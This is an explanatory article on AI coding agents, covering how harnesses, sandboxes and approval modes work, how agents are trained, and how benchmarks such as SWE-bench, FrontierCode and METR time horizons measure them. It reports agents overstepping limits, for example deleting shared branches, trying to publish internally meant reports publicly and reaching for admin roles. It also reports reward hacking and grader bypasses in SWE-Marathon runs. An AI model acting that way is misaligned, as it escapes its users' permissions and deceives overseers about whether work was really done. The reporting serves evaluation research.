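# Agentic coding: from autocomplete to autonomous software-engineering agents

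## How coding agents work and how they grew out of autocomplete

Agentic coding means handing a whole software task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, to an AI system instead of accepting suggested lines one by one. The system, called a coding agent, is a language model that repeatedly acts on the code through tools, reads the result and decides what to do next. Between 2024 and 2026, coding agents went from research prototypes to everyday tools. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), OpenAI's agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, roughly a fifth of them office workers rather than software developers.

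Coding agents grew out of autocomplete. GitHub (2021), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, previewed Copilot, an assistant that suggested whole lines or functions as a person typed. The model behind it was called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its agent. Copilot went on general sale in June 2022 as an extension for code editors, at $10 a month, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022).

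In code completion, a model takes the code around the cursor and predicts what is likely to come next. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The model never runs the code, so it gets no feedback on whether the suggestion works. The programmer still has to choose the right file, run the program and notice when something else has broken.

An agent gives the model tools and feeds their results back to it, so the model can open files it wasn't given, run the program and correct its own mistakes.

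### One bug report, followed through the loop

Suppose a user of a calendar program complains that a yearly event created on 29 February 2024 is missing from 2025. The program's code is stored in a repository, a folder that also holds the code's history and tests. Tests are small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the correct one. A developer pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

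The harness is the program around the model that runs tool calls, manages the context and enforces permissions. Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles the text the model will work from. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) lists what this text contains in Codex: general instructions, the available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may change, any notes about the project, the current folder, and finally the developer's message.

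The model can answer with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to do something, such as search the repository for the word "yearly". Only the harness can carry out the request. It runs the search, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model.

In the calendar case, the search finds six files and the agent reads two of them. One contains a function that adds a year and keeps the day and month, which gives 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist. Before changing anything, the agent writes a short test that creates the event and looks for it a year later. The test fails, reproducing the fault. The agent edits the function to use the 28th whenever a date does not exist, and the new test passes.

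Next the agent runs the project's other tests, and an old one fails. Monthly events due on the 31st go through the same function, and the April one now lands on the 28th instead of the 30th. The error output gives the test's name, the expected date and the actual date. Using this output, the model changes the fallback to the last day of the month, and all the tests pass. The agent then submits a patch, a set of changes to the repository's code. A patch submitted for review is called a pull request.

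The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. The basic design has no other signal that the task is finished.

### An interface built for a model

Early agents used tools that were designed for human programmers and suited models badly. A person can scroll past ten thousand lines of output, but a model has to take in every line, which leaves less room for other information. SWE-agent, an academic system from 2024, started from the idea that a model needs its own interface for navigating a repository, editing files and running code. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie et al., 2026) credits SWE-agent with showing that such an interface substantially improves all three.

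Agentless, from the same year, took nearly the opposite approach. Its program follows a fixed sequence in which it locates the faulty code, writes candidate edits, writes a test that reproduces the fault, and then checks the edits against that test and the existing ones. The model fills in each step but never chooses the next one, which makes a run cheap and predictable. However, if a run uncovers something late, like the broken April event above, the system cannot go back to read another file unless the designer foresaw the need.

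Han and colleagues called Agentless competitive, so it was not obvious in 2024 that coding agents needed an open-ended loop. The loop still became the dominant design in commercial products, probably because stronger models made better use of the freedom. But agents that are free to work in any order mostly settle into one similar to the order Agentless prescribed. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of agents' recorded runs by Bouzenia and Pradel, which found that the stages of locating, editing and testing recur across different agents.

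### What lets a run last for hours

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it covers both input and output. Each step of the loop adds text, so a long enough run will reach the limit.

The growing history also gets expensive, because the Codex harness resends all of it at every step. The total number of tokens sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, step 200 sends 200,000, and the 200 steps together send about 20 million. Caching removes most of this cost. As long as the new text begins with exactly the old text, the servers can reuse their earlier computation and process only the addition. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match and prevented this reuse.

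When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step that OpenAI and Anthropic both call compaction. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its agent, says the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. The guide therefore recommends putting lasting rules in the project folder, in a file named CLAUDE.md that the harness rereads after each compaction. Claude Code also writes notes for itself as it works and loads up to the first 200 lines of them at the start of each session.

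Subagents also save space. The main agent can hand a side task, such as finding every place that uses a certain function, to a second agent with its own context window. The second agent may read fifty files but return only a summary. Editing is harder to split up, because two agents may change the same code based on different assumptions. A writer at Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, once argued against multi-agent systems altogether. Ten months later, the same writer reported that a narrower kind does work, in which several agents contribute thinking but changes to the code happen one at a time.

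An agent that stops for permission every minute cannot work unattended overnight, even with a good memory. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls that make it acceptable to stop less often. A sandbox limits what commands can reach, for example by allowing access only to files in the project folder and blocking the internet. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. A tighter sandbox leaves fewer actions that need approval. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a person can undo the change, but these copies cannot restore rows that an agent has deleted from a live database.

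### Where runs break

Many failures begin with an early mistake about what the problem is. For example, if the agent's test covers only the year 2025, a patch that works only for 2025 will pass. When the SWE-agent researchers sorted their failed runs, they found some where the agent's reproduction of the bug was too specific in this way, and others where the agent never reproduced the bug, edited the wrong place or got the code wrong.

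Li and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps a coding agent. They ran SWE-agent with several models on three sets of real software tasks, each time giving it one piece of perfect information from the known solution. A test that reproduces the fault helped most on all three sets, while knowing which existing tests must keep passing helped least. Knowing where to edit fell in between, and on two of the three sets it helped less than knowing how the surrounding code runs.

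The reproduction tests in this experiment also decided whether the patch counted as correct, so the agent could see the tests it would be graded on. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran a second experiment in which a stronger model gathered the information by itself and a weaker one used it. The ranking was the same. This probably means that misjudging what would count as a fix hurts agents more than failing to find the faulty line.

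Lost context causes problems later in a run. Suppose a developer says at the start that the format of saved calendars must not change. Three hours later, after the context has been summarized twice, that instruction is gone, and the agent changes the format to make a test pass.

An agent can also announce a fix it never checked, because the loop ends when the model writes a closing message. Anthropic recommends giving the agent a check it can run, and warns that without one "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself." This works only as well as the check does. If the agent misreads the complaint and writes a test based on that misreading, the test will pass without showing that the problem is fixed.

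Some agents get past obstacles in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, including one in which an agent deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes others. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check blocked both actions. This kind of persistence is hard to separate from the kind that gets an agent past a failing test.

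### Training on tasks that tests can check

Models learn much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Coding suits this method unusually well because tests can score an attempt in seconds without a human judge, and can be run millions of times. Researchers can also create new tasks by breaking working code.

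Researchers mainly lacked projects that a computer could set up and test automatically. Han and colleagues trace how they filled this gap. SWE-Gym offered 2,438 runnable tasks from real repositories, and SWE-smith then generated 50,000 by planting bugs in 128 repositories. According to Li and colleagues, SWE-RL, from the same period, taught models to locate code, write a test that reproduces the bug, and write a patch as separate single-step skills, while later projects trained models on whole runs of the agent loop.

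An agent may take a hundred steps in a run, but the tests show only whether it passed or failed at the end, so it is hard to tell which steps helped. SWE-TRACE, a 2026 method from Han and colleagues at the phone maker vivo, tries to solve this problem at two points.

The first is in the examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers screened more than 1,000 repositories and kept the 77 that they could build and test. They planted bugs only in functions that some test exercises, which in a comparison on 25 repositories raised the share of usable tasks from 35.0% to 50.7%. Stronger models then solved the tasks. At each step these models proposed several actions, and a checker with access to the hidden repair scored every one, roughly as follows:

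score = w₁·tests + w₂·place + w₃·patch + w₄·information − w₅·length − w₆·repetition

The w's are weights. An action gains points if it improves the test results, moves closer to the faulty code, edits the code toward the true repair or finds information that helps locate the fault. It loses points for using many tokens or repeating earlier work. The checker keeps the best action and the run continues from it, so the finished examples are short and contain few detours.

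The second point is reinforcement learning itself, where no checker provides the answer. Another model grades the agent's intermediate steps against a written rubric, so the agent gets feedback during the task as well as at the end. Han and colleagues report large gains on a standard benchmark for two fairly small models.

Training on tests rewards whatever passes them, whether or not it does what the developer wants, and no amount of data fixes this. Earning a high score by satisfying the grader without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. In the calendar example, an agent could write code that recognises the exact date in the test and returns the expected answer, or it could delete the test. If either trick passes during training, the agent becomes more likely to use it again. Han and colleagues list reward hacking among the problems that current training pipelines make worse.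 Grading the steps should help, since a grader that reads them can mark down a deleted test, but a model can also learn to satisfy the grader's rubric without doing the task.

### Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex CLI

The four best-known agents started as different kinds of product. Cognition unveiled Devin, which runs in the cloud, in March 2024 and opened it to all customers that December. Cursor began as a code editor with autocomplete and later added agents. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, runs in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and works on files on the user's own computer. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI on 16 April 2025. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, described it as looking like OpenAI's version of Claude Code, but with open-source code.

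By late 2026, coding agents differ little in where they run. A Devin session can start in the terminal and move to the cloud. Claude Code runs on a laptop or on Anthropic's servers. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists Codex CLI at version 0.170.0 on 18 November, with a "command center" for tracking several agents and an optional connection to conversations in the cloud. Cursor has both local and cloud agents. It also still offers autocomplete, and one of its features marks whether each line came from a completion, an agent or a person. Cursor's name may be changing, since a page on its site is titled "Cursor is now Grok Build".

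The rules on what agents may do without approval have changed more. According to OpenAI's first instructions for Codex CLI, its default mode could read files but needed approval for every edit and nearly every command. The later default for projects under version control lets it edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it asks before going outside the folder or using the internet. If an action is neither pre-approved nor safe to sandbox, Cursor sends it to a second model for review, according to Codepipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026). Devin works in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the customer's, and Cognition lists a few kinds of approval that a session will wait for.

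Claude Code changed its default the most. It used to ask for approval before most edits and commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic defends the switch by arguing that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let the other 116 through. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made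 them careless. But the gap is so wide that a fairer test would very likely still show some of it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

As agents ask fewer questions while they work, human review moves to the end. Copilot's users judged each suggestion as it appeared, and users of the early Claude Code judged each action. Devin's customers have mostly judged finished pull requests, and users of the other products now do the same when the agents run unattended. Nuro, a self-driving company, leaves Claude Code agents running overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. Agents can now also handle some steps after opening a pull request without a person. Since August 2026, Cursor's cloud agents have monitored the pull requests they open, fixed failures in the automatic tests and dealt with comments from other bots. In Devin's release notes of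 16 November, Cognition (2026) describes a "Mark done" button that removes a session from one person's list while the agent keeps working for the session's other followers.

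## SWE-bench: testing agents on real code changes

SWE-bench, the best-known test of coding agents, gives them software problems that people have already fixed. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the roughly 11,400 that had been merged (accepted into the project's code), fixed a reported problem, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, more than a third of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

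The agent receives the problem report and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but it never sees the tests used to score it. In a typical task, the report is about 140 words long and the human fix changed around 15 lines in one function, but the agent has to search a repository of some 1,900 files to find what to change.

To grade a patch, a program applies it to the repository, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the fault is gone. The others passed both before and after, and they check that nothing else broke. The median task has one test for the fault and 51 for everything else. The scoring rule is all or nothing:

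task score = 1 if every required test passes, otherwise 0

benchmark score = tasks solved ÷ all tasks

Suppose the calendar bug from the previous section were a SWE-bench task with one test for the missing February event and 41 for the rest of the program. The agent's first patch brought the event back but moved a monthly event from 30 April to 28 April. That patch would pass 41 of the 42 tests but score zero, the same as an empty patch. This scoring rule is reasonable because the calendar shouldn't be released with that bug, but it also means a single bad test can make a task unsolvable.

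### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Claude 2, the best model in the first experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was not working as an agent, since a search program picked files that shared words with the problem report and the model wrote a patch in one attempt without running anything. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files the human had edited, it solved only 4.8%.

Agents did much better within months. In March 2024, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reported that Devin solved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%, with 45 minutes for each. The tasks were a random quarter of the full set. In May, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported 12.47% on all 2,294 tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo. The same model had solved 1.31% when it had to write its patch in one go, so nearly all of the improvement came from the loop and the tools around it. Devin's lead over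 SWE-agent means little, since a score on a sample of 570 tasks can easily be off by a point or two.

Most later scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Some of the original tasks had vague reports or tests that rejected good fixes, so OpenAI hired software engineers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each. This removed many of the unfair tasks, so scores on Verified are not directly comparable with the earlier scores, which began at 1.96%.

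The best models of early 2025 solved 40–52% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

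### Why the test wore out

By the time of that last score, OpenAI had given up on the benchmark it had helped to make. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that had given o3 trouble. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, about one in six of the 500 is seriously faulty.

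The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the problem report never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks, but some remained. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for things that the report never requested. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three separate problems. The tests check all three fixes, but the agent's instructions describe only one of the problems.

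Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks in Verified were faulty, based partly on the fact that maintainers had merged all of the original fixes. Although a merge shows that the human fix was good, it is no evidence that the tests would accept a different good fix. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These faults make the highest scores look odd. A model that scores 95% fails about 25 of the 500 tasks, so it passes at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of them. The other explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the problems or their answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, and AI companies train on public code.

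OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the problem report did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the problem report and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

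GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have given some of them away. OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for this, and people reviewed the published examples. The evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks is strong. But OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected, so how many points this adds to a score is still unknown. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared older tasks with newer ones and found little sign of memorization. But their models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

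OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

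An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reached a lower figure, finding 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. Since unsolvable tasks lower scores and weak tests raise them, leaving 30% of the tasks out of the total does not correct a score on Pro.

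According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Cognition had guarded against this in 2024 by deleting all later history from the repositories it gave Devin.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even a sound test doesn't measure whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. The project's maintainers decide this, and they turn down plenty of code that works.

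METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted 68% of the human ones. Because reviewers differ, METR measured the models against this human baseline. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

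After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when the automatic tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected many patches for quality problems, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. They rejected others for more serious faults: some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem, even though they had passed every test.

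METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. But each agent was limited to a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's objections. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of "half" applies to the agents of 2025.

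Cognition has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. For the first version of FrontierCode, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Much of that time went into a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for judging a patch. The criteria cover whether the patch works and breaks nothing, whether it stays within the scope of the request, and whether other programmers could easily read and maintain the code. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, faults that would stop a merge on their own. The score is then:

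patch score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, otherwise weight of criteria met ÷ total weight

One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, for instance, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, though it would probably have passed on SWE-bench.

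The rubric also addresses some of the flaws OpenAI found. If an agent picks a different name for a function, a language model adjusts the hidden tests to match. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there does not detect the bug. However, language models now do part of the grading, and they make mistakes that a fixed test would not.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as noticing that a reported bug also exists in similar code elsewhere. Eight models that had scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 spread over a wider range on the harder 2.0, from 17.7% to 45.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)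 reported a new record of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

That figure is an average score, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. A mergeable patch with small flaws gets less than full marks, so the share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

Cognition sells Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. It also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info". Cognition's claims about its own accuracy also need some caution, because the launch post describes an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro as a reduction in wrongly accepted patches in one place and in all grading errors elsewhere. Still, METR's maintainers, who had no product to sell, also found a wide gap between passing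 tests and deserving a merge.

### Tasks that would take a person weeks

All of these benchmarks involve changing an existing program. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 much longer tasks, most of which involve building or rebuilding a whole system, such as a working copy of the chat program Slack or a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The researchers estimate that an expert would need between 40 and 400 hours for each task, and they gave the agents between two and ten hours.

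Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, or 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models date from the first half of 2026 and include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so newer ones may well do better. The researchers also did not tell the agents how much time they had, which makes it hard for them to plan a day's work.

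526 of the failures, from about half of the tasks, were sorted by cause. In 42% the agent submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Almost all showed signs of poor checking, and the agent could plausibly have found the fault before submitting if it had written better tests. Within each task, the runs that used the most tokens passed slightly less often than those that used the fewest.

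Long runs also give an agent time to look for shortcuts. An agent that has to build a compiler could secretly hand the work to an existing one. Desai and colleagues had a language model read the record of every run and rate how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward cheating, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader, but none of these passed. Before release, the researchers had told an agent to try to cheat on each task, fixed the loopholes it found, and added checks for forbidden shortcuts.

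The rate of reward hacking varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The harness also seems to matter. Reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Codex CLI and 57% in an open-source harness.

Desai and colleagues treat all of these rates as lower bounds because their audit can detect only cheating that leaves a trace. For example, an agent might fit its code to the visible tests without writing that it is doing so. If that code also passed the hidden tests, the run would count as a success.

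## Time horizons: measuring agents by the length of task they complete

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A SWE-bench score of 80% doesn't show how large a job an agent can take on, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models once their scores approach 100%. Time horizons have no upper limit, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same chart.

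### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes. Making a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster takes about 8 hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

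To get those times, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.

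A model then attempts the same tasks inside a harness. METR now makes six separate runs at each task, and human reviewers check any run that looks like reward hacking. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α. The slope, β, sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which log₂(t) = α ÷ β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is ln 4, or 1.386.

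METR's first figures for GPT-5, in August 2025, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve:

doublings from 25 to 137 minutes = log₂(137 ÷ 25) = 2.45

β = 1.386 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 0.57

An eight-hour task is more than three times as long as GPT-5's 137-minute horizon. That is 1.81 more doublings, which lowers the left side to about −1.02 and gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success. On a one-hour task, which is less than half as long as the horizon, the same curve gives 66%. GPT-5's chance of success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

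### What a two-hour horizon means

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent can also run all night without doing a task that METR would count as long. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

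A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure therefore won't help on many tasks.

"Human time" means the time a task takes someone new to the project. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code and found that they took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

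The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program to check the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR has found that agents do much worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work, which fits its finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass their tests.

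### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

METR revised the tasks in January 2026. It removed 15 and added 73, for a total of 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. But METR found that the doubling time since 2023 had dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because the revised tasks gave the same models different horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

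Models could soon complete most of the new set as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few were left.

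With so few informative tasks, small decisions about the analysis began to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

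The November update raised the measurement ceiling with longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. They also report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which works out to about 10-fold growth a year.

The jump from 3.3-fold to 10-fold probably reflects a speedup that began around 2024, not a sudden one in 2026. The seven-month doubling time averages over all the years since 2019, but in its January revision METR had already estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. That is slightly faster than 3.6 months, which suggests that the pace has roughly held, although the two estimates come from different tasks.

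Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that no program can score. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, and they are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. The press coverage was more negative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In another task, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

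Both accounts can be right, since a model can improve a great deal and still produce nothing an expert would use. One would also expect such a gap from training that rewards passing tests, because nobody can write a quick test for whether a research idea is good. In the title of its update, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

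METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the formula's straight line with a curve that could bend. They found that average difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and stays close to METR's straight line elsewhere.

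An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on METR's chart. The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, and some of the corrected estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, by all 12 of their measures.

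They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, and got almost the same chart as METR's. The chart may be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are off. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than those METR has now. If difficulty levels off again at, say, 50 to 200 hours, horizons will rise sharply when models reach that range, even if the models have not improved much.

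The trend's future is less certain. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits four reasonable models to the January 2026 version of the data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

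According to the same reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. These have always been the weaker numbers, and METR (2026) calls them "kind of an afterthought". It explains that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom separately. If a model improves on very long tasks but stays the same on short ones, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall.

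The doubling time is less sensitive to measurement error than any single horizon. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, but models would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than estimated, which is one year at the November rate. An error that grows over time would matter more because it would change the trend itself. That could happen if models are improving faster on tidy tasks with automatic scoring than on ordinary work.

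### Horizons inside AI companies

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

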